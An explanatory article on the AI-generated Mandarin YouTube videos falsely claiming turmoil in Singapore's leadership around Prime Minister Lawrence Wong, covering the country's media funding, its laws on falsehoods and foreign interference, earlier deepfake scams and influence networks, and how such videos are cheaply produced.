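# The AI-generated YouTube videos about Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong

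## Singapore's leadership, news media and laws on online falsehoods

In late 2025 and early 2026, dozens of YouTube channels published AI-generated Mandarin videos that told false stories about Singapore. In February 2026 the Singapore broadcaster CNA counted nearly 300 of them on more than 30 channels. Seven in ten attacked the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. Many claimed that the country's leadership was in "turmoil" or "internal strife", according to *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn’t* (2026) by Benjamin Ang, a security researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS). No public evidence identifies the people who ran the channels, and the government chose not to use its main law on online falsehoods against them.

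### Wong, Lee and the handover of 2024

Wong is Singapore's fourth prime minister. He entered politics in 2011 with the People's Action Party (PAP), which has governed since before independence. He ran the ministries of culture, national development and education before becoming prime minister. He is also finance minister and the party's secretary-general, according to The Straits Times' *Changes in Singapore’s Cabinet* (2026).

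On 15 May 2024 Wong succeeded Lee Hsien Loong, who had led Singapore for two decades. Lee's father, Lee Kuan Yew, had led it for 31 years, and the Associated Press report *Wong sworn in as Singapore’s fourth prime minister* (Ng, 2024) described the day as the end of a family dynasty. The PAP had long prepared for the change, and in November 2023 Lee said he would hand over to Wong within a year. Lee's office announced the date only a month ahead, and it came as a surprise, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Change of leadership in Singapore*. Wong had the unanimous support of the PAP's members of parliament, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on the Handover Date (Apr 2024)* (2024), though a ruling party's own statement of unity is weak evidence about its private disagreements. Still, Lee left about six months before his own deadline, which suggests that he was not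 clinging to office.

Lee stayed in the cabinet after stepping down. The Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2024)* (2024) lists him as senior minister, an advisory post, which he kept in the reshuffle of July 2026, at the age of 74. The makers of the videos built their invented power struggle on this fact. The arrangement is ordinary in Singapore, but to a viewer abroad, a former leader in his successor's cabinet may look like a rival who refused to go. The 2024 list includes a second senior minister, Teo Chee Hean. Every holder of the title had previously been prime minister or deputy prime minister until July 2026, when K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, received it.

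### Language, China and the United States

Singapore has four official languages: English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. In the 2020 census, nearly half of residents reported speaking English most often at home. Ang notes that use of the other three varies with age, education, social position and immigration status. A video in Mandarin therefore reaches some parts of the population far more than others.

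The census figure does not show how many residents rely on Chinese-language media, because many Singaporeans speak one language at home and read the news in another. The newspaper group SPH Media reached 70% of residents in 2024, but its reach fell among young people and in the "vernacular" languages (Chinese, Malay and Tamil), according to the government's reply to members of parliament in the Leader of the Opposition's *SPH Media Trust* (2025). Some of that audience has presumably moved to YouTube and other platforms, but the figures do not show how much.

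Most Singaporeans are ethnic Chinese. China is the country's largest trading partner, the United States military uses Singaporean bases, and successive governments have declined to choose between the two. Official accounts of foreign interference involve more than one country. In its *First Reading of Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Bill* (2021), the Ministry of Home Affairs accused an American diplomat of cultivating lawyers in the 1980s to join the opposition. The ministry's *HIC Provisions of the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act to Take Effect* (2022) describes a campaign in 2016 and 2017, during a period of tension with a country it does not name. Social media accounts that had been inactive for years posted commentaries and videos against Singapore's foreign policy, and these then spread through chat apps.

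Foreign interference campaigns often appeal to "a larger racial identity, beyond the Singaporean identity", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Bill*. This is one reason people may suspect China when a wave of hostile videos appears in Mandarin. The language alone is weak evidence of where the videos came from, since Mandarin speakers in Malaysia, Taiwan or Singapore could have made them.

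### Who pays for the newsrooms

CNA, The Straits Times and Lianhe Zaobao, three of Singapore's most important news outlets, all have financial ties to the government that the videos attacked. CNA is part of Mediacorp, a broadcaster owned by the state investment company Temasek. The government has allocated Mediacorp about S$380 million a year over the past five financial years, according to The Online Citizen's *Josephine Teo touts state-funded media as bulwark against misinformation* (2026).

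The Straits Times is the main English-language daily. Lianhe Zaobao, its Chinese-language counterpart, turned 100 in 2023. Both belong to SPH Media Trust, a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders. It took over the newspapers of a listed company in December 2021, and the government then promised it up to S$180 million a year for five years. The payment for the 2024 financial year was higher, at S$260.6 million, with a further S$28.9 million available if the trust met its targets. *MDDI's response to PQ on Total Government Funding for SPH Media Trust* (2025), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes the sum as in line with the funding agreement.

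Funding is only one of the government's links to SPH Media Trust. State Media Monitor's *SPH Media Trust (SMT)*, an assessment of state control over the group, classes it as "Captured Public / State-Managed", citing its leadership, its guarantor members and the rules on management shares. These newspaper shares carry extra votes, and only people approved by the government may hold them. According to the assessment, no statute protects the newsrooms, and the funding agreement runs out in 2027.

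As soon as the government had committed money to SPH Media Trust, Pritam Singh, then leader of the opposition, asked in Parliament how the government would assure Singaporeans that allegations of political interference would not taint the trust's content. The Leader of the Opposition's *Update on Discussion with SPH Media Trust on Funding Support Measures* (2022) prints the exchange. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, began her answer by saying that S$180 million was a ceiling and that the actual amount would depend on what the trust invested in. Two years later, in the Leader of the Opposition's *Funding for SPH Media Trust* (2024), she listed "projecting Singapore's perspectives to the rest of the world" among the group's tasks.

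By early 2026, AI-generated falsehoods had become an argument for this funding. On 24 February, Henry Kwek, a PAP member of parliament, called The Straits Times, Lianhe Zaobao, CNA and The Business Times the country's "trust infrastructure" and asked for sustainable government funding for them, as Mothership (2026) reported. In early March, Teo said her ministry would help the publicly funded media keep their reach and strengthen their fact-checking.

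A newsroom that exposes a wave of fake videos also strengthens the case for its own budget, a good part of which comes from the government. This matters less for claims that readers can check. Anyone can compare a YouTube video, while it is still online, with what CNA reported. It is much harder for an outsider to check how reporters chose the videos, or whether they were as critical of the government's response as they were of the channels. Ang's team at RSIS also examined channels of this kind, which provides some corroboration, although his article first ran in The Straits Times.

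### Disinformation, influence operations and deepfakes

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. It is called misinformation when the intent is absent or unknown. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it or how it works. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is when accounts act together while misleading people about their identities or the links between them. A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording, made or altered with AI, in which a real person appears to say or do something they never said or did.

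A video might use a computer-generated voice, imitating nobody in particular, to read a script about a plot by Lee to remove Wong over genuine footage of Parliament. If its maker knows the script is false, the video is AI-generated disinformation, but it is not a deepfake, because the footage is real and no real person appears to say anything invented. It would be a deepfake if the maker cloned Wong's voice and had it announce his resignation over the same footage. Viewers who have learned to look for odd lips and hands would find nothing wrong with the footage in the first video, and a law against deepfakes would not cover it.

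Whether such a video is part of an influence operation depends on facts outside the video. Ang's team found that some channels laid rapid voice-overs on stock or old television footage, while others had a single presenter speaking to the camera. The channels often used the same script word for word, which is good evidence of a common source or of copying but does not show whether the people behind them wanted to weaken a government or earn advertising money.

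### What the three laws allow

Three general laws are relevant to videos like these. *MDDI's Response to PQ on Threat Assessment*, a March 2026 summary from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, presents all three as safeguards against AI-generated content. Election law also bans deepfakes that misrepresent candidates. The three general laws differ in who decides and what that person must first establish.

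The Broadcasting Act is the least useful law in this case. Since February 2023 it has let a regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), order a social media service to block or remove "egregious" content, as IMDA's *Directions served under section 64(5)(b) of the Broadcasting Act* explains. IMDA must be satisfied that such content is on the service and that users in Singapore can access it. A platform that fails to comply risks a fine of up to S$1 million, and more for each day the offence continues. The amending law on Singapore Statutes Online lists what counts as egregious content: suicide and self-harm, violence, sexual violence, the sexual exploitation of children, dangers to public health, hostility between racial or religious groups, and terrorism. This list does not cover a false story about a cabinet feud unless the story also sets racial or religious groups against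 each other, though regulations can add to the list.

The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019), known as POFMA, reaches much further. Any minister may use it if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister considers an order to be in the public interest. The Act defines these terms broadly. A statement is false if it is misleading, even in part or only in its context. It counts as communicated in Singapore once a single user there can access it online. The public interest includes security, public health and finances, friendly relations with other countries, elections, peace between groups, and public confidence in the government. The Act does not cover opinions, since it defines a statement of fact as one that a reasonable person would take as a representation of fact.

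Ang writes that the videos are "not explicitly illegal" and therefore escape regulation. That seems to conflict with the text of this law. A minister can order a correction without showing that a video broke any law, and an invented plot inside the cabinet looks like a false statement of fact that could lower confidence in the government.

The usual order is a correction direction. It requires the person who spread the statement to publish a notice saying that it is false or giving the government's account of the facts, even if the person did not know it was false. The original can stay online, according to the POFMA Office's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act*. In more serious cases, a minister can order the person to stop communicating the statement. Both kinds of order can be sent to people abroad, but they may achieve little against an anonymous channel owner in another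 country.

The Act, as published on Singapore Statutes Online, lets a minister give orders to the platform without knowing who made a video. YouTube could be ordered to show a correction to every user in Singapore who opens the video, or to block the video there. A minister can have an account stopped from reaching users in Singapore, either for up to three months or indefinitely, but must also determine that a bot controls the account or that its holder is posing as someone else to mislead users. Relevant signs include the account's creation date and details that point to a different country from the one its holder claims. The requirement could matter for YouTube channels with invented brand names, which hide their owners without plainly impersonating anyone.

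A person who wants to contest an order must ask the minister to change or cancel it before going to the High Court. The court can set aside a correction direction on three grounds: the person did not communicate the statement, the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. These grounds do not include whether the order served the public interest. Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed* describes court challenges from the law's first five years. The courts dismissed six of them in full and allowed one in part, and the appellant withdrew another. The Manila Bulletin's *Singapore passes law against harmful social media content* (2022) reports that activists and technology companies have called the law restrictive.

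The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021, or FICA, covers online material based on its origin, whether or not it is false. It targets hostile information campaigns, which the Ministry of Home Affairs describes as the use of online tools and sophisticated information operations to advance a foreign country's interests. The powers against such campaigns have been in force since July 2022, and only the home affairs minister can decide to use them. The ministry's 2021 statement on the bill sets out four conditions for most orders: there is communications activity; a foreign principal, meaning the foreign party behind it, conducts it or has someone do so on its behalf; the activity has led to material being published in Singapore; and the minister judges that an order is in the public interest. Singaporeans who express their own views are exempt, as are foreigners who comment openly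 under their own names.

If the conditions hold, the minister can have content blocked in Singapore, make platforms and broadcasters carry a government warning, or cut a website off from advertising money. The second condition is difficult to meet for anonymous videos because it requires a finding about who is behind them. Two other powers have lower thresholds. The minister can demand information from a platform on suspicion that a foreign principal is planning a campaign, and can have an account's content blocked if there is reason to believe that someone is using the account for one. The government can therefore investigate, and even block channels, before establishing who runs them.

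Appeals go first to the minister and then to a tribunal made up of a Supreme Court judge and two people from outside the government. The tribunal's decision is final. The Ministry of Home Affairs says these cases are kept out of open court because they may involve sensitive intelligence. While the bill was before Parliament, the lawyer Harpreet Singh objected that it set "an extremely low bar" for the public interest and did not require orders to be proportionate. The ministry rejected this in *MHA's Statement in Response to Media Queries* (2021), saying that the public-interest test already includes proportionality.

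## Earlier fake videos about Singapore's leaders, 2023 to 2025

Fake videos of Singapore's leaders had circulated for about two years before the Mandarin channels drew attention. Many tried to lure people into investment fraud. Political ones were rarer, but several appeared before late 2025, and the main techniques of the Wong videos had already been used by then.

### Scams that used the leaders' faces

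On 11 December 2023 Wong, then deputy prime minister, warned on Facebook about deepfakes in which he appeared to endorse products. He also denied a false claim that the government was planning a Covid-19 "circuit breaker", the local term for a lockdown. Lee, still prime minister, posted a warning on 29 December about a deepfake of himself, according to The Straits Times' *PM Lee warns against responding to deepfake videos* (2023). In it he seemed to recommend a cryptocurrency scheme to an interviewer from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. The scammers had apparently altered a real interview from March 2023. At the end of the video, the presenter urged viewers to click a link and register.

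A third fake that month showed Ho Ching, Lee's wife and a former chief executive of Temasek. *Public urged to be on guard as deepfake content will grow* (Chia, 2023) reported that it ran as a paid advertisement on YouTube, before the videos people had chosen to watch. Google removed the advertisement and closed the channel behind it, but did not say whether anyone had vetted the advertisement before it ran.

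The scams continued after the handover. In June 2024 Lee warned of another video promoting an investment scam, according to The Nation's *Lee Hsien Loong warns video promoting investment scam on social media* (2024). In March 2025 Wong said that fakes of him selling cryptocurrency and help with permanent-residence applications had appeared in his own feed. Some of them used a clone of his voice, according to CNA's *PM Wong warns of deepfakes of him promoting scam products, services* (2025). Victims in Singapore lost a record S$1.1 billion to scams of all kinds in 2024, according to Bangkok Post's *Deepfakes of Singapore PM ‘used to sell crypto’*, but that total does not separate out losses to deepfake scams.

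Group-IB, a cybersecurity company, traced how one of these schemes worked. The scammers bought Google advertisements through 28 verified advertiser accounts, most of them registered in Bulgaria, and set them to appear only to people in Singapore. A click led through an intermediate page to a fake CNA site, where a deepfake of Wong endorsed an investment programme. Visitors who left their contact details then got phone calls pressing them to deposit money. Group-IB counted at least 3,808 users in Singapore who clicked in a single month, and estimated that 685 of them reached the malicious sites and stayed. The company sells protection against such threats, so it has some reason to stress how sophisticated they are, but the scheme was clearly meant to make money, since every step led victims towards a payment.

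The government treated these fakes as a crime problem. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the police disrupted about 2,000 Facebook advertisements and accounts that impersonated senior office holders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). In September 2025, the police ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to use stronger facial recognition in Singapore and to prioritise reports from users there. Scams impersonating the leaders covered by the order then fell, but the scammers switched to impersonating people it did not cover, as the ministry acknowledged in a second statement under the same title (2026).

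More elaborate frauds followed. In May 2026 the police released footage of a fake Zoom meeting about the Strait of Hormuz, in which a deepfake of Wong gave the closing remarks and acknowledged the victim's attendance. Someone posing as a lawyer then asked the victim for a transfer, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The victim, a businessman, lost at least S$4.9 million, according to the OECD's *Singapore Businessman Scammed via Deepfake Impersonation of Government Officials* (2026).

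### Shadow Play, a YouTube network with synthetic voices

The closest precedent for the form of the Wong videos was a network of English-language YouTube channels, unrelated to Singapore, that praised China and disparaged the United States. *Shadow Play* (2023), published in December by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, counted at least 30 channels in the network. Since about mid-2022 they had published more than 4,500 videos and collected just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. That averages roughly 150 videos a channel and under 27,000 views a video, though a few very popular videos could account for much of the total.

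Most of the content was video essays, in which a computer-generated voice argued a case over supporting images. Some channels used AI avatars, including one made by the Chinese technology company Sogou. ASPI believed this was among the first influence operations to combine video essays with AI voice-overs. It sorted the videos into six narratives, including that China was winning the technology war and that the United States was heading for collapse. Several channels claimed that China had produced a 1-nanometre chip without a lithography machine, the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon.

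ASPI studied only the channels it saw as the core of the network, and thought the full network was probably larger. It found signs of a genuine audience in the comments under the videos, but could not tell whether the view counts reflected real viewers, artificial inflation or both. It said YouTube would have to investigate.

ASPI thought it likely that a Mandarin-speaking actor ran the campaign, but the operators' behaviour did not closely match that of any state actor known to run such operations. As a preliminary view, ASPI suggested that the operator could be a commercial one working with "some degree of state direction, funding or encouragement". A company that a government merely encourages, rather than directs, may be following its own commercial interest instead of carrying out policy. One channel had also taken money from American and Canadian companies to support its videos.

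ASPI sent its findings to YouTube on 7 December. By the next day YouTube had removed 19 of the channels, ten for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and nine for spam. ASPI considered them all part of a single network, so a removal for spam is poor evidence that a channel's owner had no political aim.

By 2025 the format had become common. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* documents another YouTube operation, in which more than 29 accounts published videos between March and December of that year. The channels typically produced about two videos a day from AI narration, stock footage and templates, using the automated video tool InVideo. The study likens the operation to Shadow Play. But anyone can buy the tools, so a shared style is weak evidence that two networks have the same owner.

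### The Guo Wengui accounts and the handover of 2024

A coordinated video campaign targeted Singapore's leadership in the weeks before Wong took office. Between 17 April and 10 May 2024, 92 accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok published over 120 posts with videos about the handover, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Account Restriction Directions Under the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021* (2024). They alleged that a foreign actor controlled Singapore and had been behind the selection of its new generation of leaders. The ministry did not name the foreign actor, but Ng and Devaraj identified it as China in *S’pore orders social media sites to block 95 accounts* (2024).

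The ministry linked the 92 accounts to Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman in self-imposed exile, and to organisations he had founded with Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump. It added three accounts belonging to a Singapore chapter of one of those organisations, for a total of 95. It cited its own investigations for the link to Guo, and a 2021 study by the research company Graphika for his wider record. In its statement, the ministry listed the accounts but did not explain how investigators connected them to Guo, so outsiders have to take the link largely on trust.

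On 19 July 2024 the home affairs minister used FICA, the foreign interference law, against online accounts for the first time. An account restriction direction under section 21(1) of the Act required the five platforms to take all reasonable steps to stop the accounts from interacting with users in Singapore. The ministry said one of its reasons was that there were grounds to believe Guo's network could use the accounts for hostile information campaigns. The accounts were offline in Singapore by 20 July, according to The Star's *95 social media accounts linked to Chinese businessman blocked* (2024).

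The order seems to have mattered more for the precedent it set than for the protection it gave. In August a minister of state told Parliament that the posts had had "low reach" locally. The Ministry of Home Affairs had detected no more posts after 10 May, ten weeks before the order, and had found no evidence that anyone based in Singapore was responsible, according to its *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Details Regarding Posts* (2024).

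Ng and Devaraj describe videos of Guo speaking Mandarin, occasionally with automated English voice-overs. The posts accused Beijing of controlling Singapore, so a viewer who took the Mandarin as a sign of Beijing's involvement would have blamed the government the posts were attacking.

In June 2024, Lee warned of two deepfakes on TikTok that did not promote investments. They used footage of his real speeches and interviews, with altered audio, to make him appear to comment on relations between the United States and China and on tensions in the South China Sea. One had more than 146,000 views and the other over 190,000, according to TODAY's *SM Lee warns of 'malicious' deepfake videos* (2024). Lee wrote that the motive "may not be commercial" and that someone wanted people to think the views were his or the government's. TikTok removed the videos. Nobody publicly identified the makers, who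 may only have wanted an audience.

### The 2025 election and the ban on deepfakes of candidates

Parliament debated a ban on deepfakes of election candidates in October 2024 and supported it unanimously. Teo (2024), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, set out four tests, all of which a piece of content must meet before the ban applies:

- It is online election advertising, or includes some. The term covers anything that one can reasonably regard as intended to help or harm a candidate or party.
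- Someone has generated or manipulated it digitally, whether with AI or with older methods such as dubbing.
- It depicts a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
- It is realistic enough for some members of the public reasonably to believe it.

The ban applies even if the content flatters the candidate or carries a label admitting the use of AI. It does not cover cartoons, obvious memes, private messages or reports by authorised news agencies. The returning officer, who runs the election, can order people and platforms to take content down. A social media company that refuses can be fined up to S$1 million, and anyone else can be fined up to S$1,000, jailed for up to 12 months, or both. The officer relies heavily on the candidate's own declaration that a video is false, and a candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration can lose their seat.

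The ban runs only from the formal calling of an election to the close of polling, and it protects only candidates. Members of parliament questioned these limits. Joan Pereira, for example, asked why the bill left out content that misrepresents candidates indirectly, such as an AI-generated podcast about their past. Teo replied, in her *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024), that people tend to discount hearsay, which she compared to coffee-shop talk, but may accept a realistic deepfake as fact. Her argument is plausible for a single rumour but less convincing when dozens of channels that look like news programmes repeat the same rumour, as happened a year later.

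The ban first took effect on 15 April 2025, when the election was called for 3 May. Fakes were already circulating. *Will deepfakes impact Singapore's GE2025 election?* (Siew, 2025) described one in which Lee Kuan Yew rose from his grave and another in which the opposition politician Chee Soon Juan confronted Wong in public. Also on 15 April, the former president Halimah Yacob said that a video had used a recreation of her voice to make "certain negative statements" about the government, according to Mothership (2025). She filed a police report, according to the South China Morning Post. Halimah was not standing for election, so the new ban could not have covered the video, although POFMA might have.

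CNA found 73 AI-generated videos about the election posted between 15 and 19 April, all on TikTok. It had found 64 in the month before, so the rate had risen from about two a day to about 15, according to a news agency's account of CNA's report carried by The Week, *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). CNA judged that 11 of the 73 might have broken the law because they contained generated or manipulated images of prospective candidates. Wong featured in seven of the 11. Many of the videos would not have fooled anyone, since they showed politicians in football kit, imperial robes or a Wonder Woman costume.

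The most widely circulated of the potentially unlawful clips had a Thai soundtrack. It ran for over two minutes and combined an AI-generated portrait of Wong with a text-to-speech voice. Its caption correctly announced that Parliament had been dissolved. It had more than 70,000 plays on TikTok. The maker may simply have wanted traffic from viewers in Thailand.

CNA counted another 16 videos separately from the eleven. These combined real footage of prospective candidates with AI avatars or synthetic voice-overs. They attracted less attention than the deepfakes but were closer in technique to the 2026 videos.

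After the election, Teo said that Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes and large-scale coordinated misinformation, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister*. CNA's figures fit that judgement, at least for TikTok, where the clips were numerous but few seem to have been serious attempts to deceive.

### How the cases compare

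| Case | Apparent purpose | Language | Volume | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam deepfakes of leaders, from December 2023 | Money from victims | English in at least some cases | About 2,000 Facebook advertisements and accounts disrupted in a year | Altered faces and cloned voices |
| Shadow Play, 2022 to 2023 | Promoting China over the United States, with some income | English | More than 4,500 videos on at least 30 channels | Synthetic voice-overs, some avatars |
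| Guo Wengui accounts, April to May 2024 | Portraying Singapore's new leaders as China's choice | Mandarin, some English voice-overs | Over 120 posts from 92 accounts | Apparently minor |
| TikTok deepfakes of Lee, June 2024 | Unknown, with political content | Not reported | Two videos | False speech over real footage |
| Election clips, April 2025 | Mixed, including jokes | Varied, including Thai | 73 videos in five days | Generated images, avatars and synthetic voices |
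| YouTube videos about Wong, late 2025 to early 2026 | Disputed | Mandarin | Nearly 300 videos on more than 30 channels | AI-generated narration and presenters |

Fake videos of Wong and a coordinated campaign about his succession had both appeared before the Mandarin videos of 2026, and Shadow Play had used the same production method on a much larger scale. The 2026 videos were new in applying that method to the leadership of one small country, in Mandarin, for months with no election under way. There were more than twice as many of them as there had been posts in the Guo campaign.

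The videos' purposes are harder to compare. Scammers have to tell victims where to send money, and Guo's network promoted a cause he had championed openly. A false story about a cabinet feud gives no such clue to its purpose, and Shadow Play suggests that political and financial motives can coexist.

The government's earlier measures did not fit such videos well. Its orders to Meta dealt with impersonation scams on Facebook, and the election ban had ended when the polls closed on 3 May 2025. The Guo order was the nearest precedent, but in that case the Ministry of Home Affairs had named a foreign party behind the accounts. At the end of January 2026, the Guo order was still the only one on *FICA HIC Directions Issued*, the ministry's list of published directions against hostile information campaigns.

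## How the videos were made and first reported, late 2025 to early February 2026

### The first videos and the clip of 17 January

The Mandarin videos surfaced on YouTube in late 2025, according to the CNA investigation that ran in the South China Morning Post as *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos*. The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026) says they began in late 2024. That is probably a mistake, since the same article says the videos surfaced "over several weeks", and Benjamin Ang of RSIS, writing in February 2026, dated them to "recent months". The exact start may be impossible to establish because some of the clips and channels have since disappeared.

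Fadli Fawzi, an MP from the opposition Workers' Party, filed a parliamentary question about an early video, dated 17 January 2026, claiming that "Singapore's Lawrence Wong's resignation is a foregone conclusion". The double possessive suggests a title translated from Chinese. Neither the question nor the reply, which MDDI (2026) published in March, names the channel or gives the video's view count. The ministry took Fawzi to mean a group of accounts that had recently published many AI-generated videos with invented claims about domestic politics and foreign policy. It did not discuss the clip separately.

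The January clip predicted that Wong would certainly resign, which is harder to disprove than a report that he had already gone, because the prediction can be repeated for months. The Online Citizen notes that other video titles said he had "fallen from power". Anyone who checked the day's news could see that this was false.

That same week, on 14 January, Parliament voted to express regret over Pritam Singh's conduct and to state its view that his conviction and conduct made him unsuitable to remain leader of the opposition (Wong, 2026, *Statement by PM Lawrence Wong on the Leader of the Opposition*). The vote may have helped the clip find viewers, although it hurt the prime minister's main opponent and so did not support a story about Wong's fall. Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS), may have had the vote in mind when he said in early February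 that attention to recent political developments was driving engagement with such videos, particularly among people with anti-establishment leanings.

### Lianhe Zaobao's report of 5 February

Lianhe Zaobao broke the story on 5 February, almost three weeks before CNA. Its headline, 瞎编新加坡政坛"变天" AI量产假视频损信任, roughly means "Making up an 'upheaval' in Singapore politics: mass-produced AI fakes damage trust". The word 变天 (*biantian*) literally means a change in the weather, but is also an idiom for a change of regime.

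According to Fawzi (2026), in *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On AI and Media Literacy*, the newspaper documented a surge of sensational videos claiming that rivals were forcing Wong out amid intense power struggles. The makers produced them entirely with AI, "within minutes", at a reported cost of US$1 to US$2 for a 20-minute video. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information told Zaobao that it had seen multiple accounts publishing fabricated claims of this kind. Its spokesperson pointed to existing public education measures and asked people to rely on official sources and not to share unverified content. The government had therefore publicly acknowledged the videos well before CNA published its investigation.

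Tung, Zaobao's outside expert, thought that most Singaporeans were educated enough to see through sensational or implausible claims, according to NUS Computing's *Fabricating Political Upheaval in Singapore* (2026), a summary by his faculty. He warned that some videos might not only earn money from traffic but also use invented news to promote products or services deceptively. The summary gives no example of a video about Wong that sold anything. Tung considered such content hard to regulate and suggested that it might be best to "counter AI with AI", much as email services filter spam but cannot stop people from sending it.

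Zaobao seems to have described the wave of videos without measuring it. CNA later counted nearly 300 videos, and Malay Mail (2026) summarised CNA's findings on 25 February. Neither Fawzi nor NUS Computing mentions any suspect in connection with Zaobao's article.

At least five weeks passed between the first videos and this first report. Ang argues that most experts monitor online information mainly in English, so they miss early signs of hostile campaigns in other languages. The order of events partly supports him, since a Chinese-language newspaper was the first to report the videos. But the ministry had also noticed the accounts by then.

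### From script to upload

Ang describes a "low-cost assembly line" that automates everything from the script to the captions. Tung described much the same sequence on Channel 8, a Mandarin television channel, in April 2026, according to NUS Computing's *AI-generated misinformation targets Singapore* (2026). Both were describing how people make such videos in general, and neither claimed inside knowledge of a particular channel.

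A language model first writes the narration script. Ang names two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Ernie, as examples of the tools in use. No public report gives a figure for the human work that AI replaced, but the running time allows a rough estimate. At about 250 characters a minute, a Mandarin narrator reads some 5,000 characters in 20 minutes. A practised writer might need most of a day to write that much.

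Next, speech software reads the script aloud. A human narrator would need a quiet place to record and at least the 20 minutes of running time, plus retakes. The Shadow Play network was already using synthetic voices on YouTube in 2022 and 2023. Its channels began publishing months before ChatGPT's release, so people presumably wrote at least the early scripts. Automatic scriptwriting is probably the bigger change since then.

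The pictures come from stock libraries or old television broadcasts, and editing software fits them to the narration. An editor working by hand could easily spend several hours finding and cutting enough material to fill 20 minutes. Using old footage also means the maker doesn't have to generate 20 minutes of new, convincing video, which would be the most demanding task for a computer.

Captioning once required someone to listen to the whole recording and type it out, but the text of these videos already exists, so software only has to match it to the sound. The subtitles in CNA's sample were in traditional Chinese characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, whereas Singapore and mainland China use simplified ones. Software converts between the two at almost no cost.

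The last step is to upload the video with a title, a thumbnail and hashtags. Many of the uploaders added hashtags naming Singapore or Wong so that YouTube searches for either would return their videos, a tactic known as search poisoning. Titles and thumbnails matter in other networks of this type as well. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, describes channels that covered the war in Ukraine with AI-written scripts, synthetic anchors and fabricated headlines. A January 2026 video from one channel, Expert News, had a catchy title and a bright thumbnail, and claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

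A language model can suggest topics, but a person still has to decide that a channel will be about Singapore's prime minister, open the accounts, collect any advertising income and start again when YouTube closes a channel. Nobody has to check the finished video. Finding out what happened is a large part of an honest news programme's costs, and people who invent stories avoid that expense with or without AI.

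The presenter may also be a real person. Tani's *Paid actors, AI writing* (2026), an article for the news site Semafor, described an American video business in which actors read AI-written scripts about politics to the camera. One actor, "William", sat at his kitchen table and read a script about New York's mayor, and the video drew more than 474,000 views. Other operators have replaced actors with computer-generated presenters. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) documented a later set of such videos in July 2026.

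AI companies have limited power to interrupt this chain. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests or close a customer's account. But such tools now run on ordinary desktop computers, where those safeguards don't apply, as Tung pointed out in an interview summarised in NUS Computing's *Jack Ma spreading misinformation, or is he?*. He was discussing later fakes that used the likeness of Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Their makers had to imitate a famous face, which is harder than putting a voice over old footage.

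### What US$1 to US$2 a video leaves out

At the reported price, 300 videos would cost between US$300 and US$600. If each ran for 20 minutes, they would total 100 hours, but the public reports do not give an average length.

If one person had needed two working days to write, record, edit and caption each video by hand, 300 videos would have taken 600 working days, or well over two years of full-time work. Before AI, a small company or a government office could have produced that many, but one person motivated by a grudge or advertising income could not have done so in a few months.

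If the videos really take only minutes to make, a channel could publish new ones faster than a reporter could watch the old ones. Watching all 100 hours would take two and a half ordinary working weeks, even without checking any claims. CNA spent three weeks analysing its sample.

The price is poorly supported. Fawzi took it from Zaobao's article and called it a reported figure. Ang repeated it three weeks after Zaobao and credited it to unnamed "researchers". Neither explains who calculated it, which tools it covers or whether it comes from the channels that attacked Wong. Ang may have relied on the same source as Zaobao, so his use of the number is not independent confirmation. The price is plausible for a synthetic voice over recycled footage, but less so for 20 minutes of newly generated video.

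As Ang describes it, the price covers production from scriptwriting to captioned video. It excludes the accounts, the operators' time and any paid promotion. Some of the experts CNA consulted thought bots might account for some of the views, and if the operators bought that traffic, it could easily have cost more than the videos. Operators can upload the same files to a replacement channel for free, but the new channel starts without subscribers. The channels in CNA's sample also attacked other world leaders, so the 300 videos about Singapore were only part of their output.

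Even if the true production cost were ten times higher, the total would be US$3,000 to US$6,000, which many individuals could afford. The Online Citizen describes the campaign as having "suspected foreign or well-funded backing". The number of videos is not evidence that the campaign was well funded, though heavy spending on promotion would be.

### Old footage, single presenters and shared scripts

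Ang called the channels his team examined "a motley collection". Some used recycled footage and others a single presenter, but they often shared scripts word for word. In his commentary, Ang does not say how many channels the team looked at or how it chose them, so it is unclear what proportion shared scripts. He describes channels on both YouTube and TikTok that covered regional politics, so the team's interest was wider than Wong.

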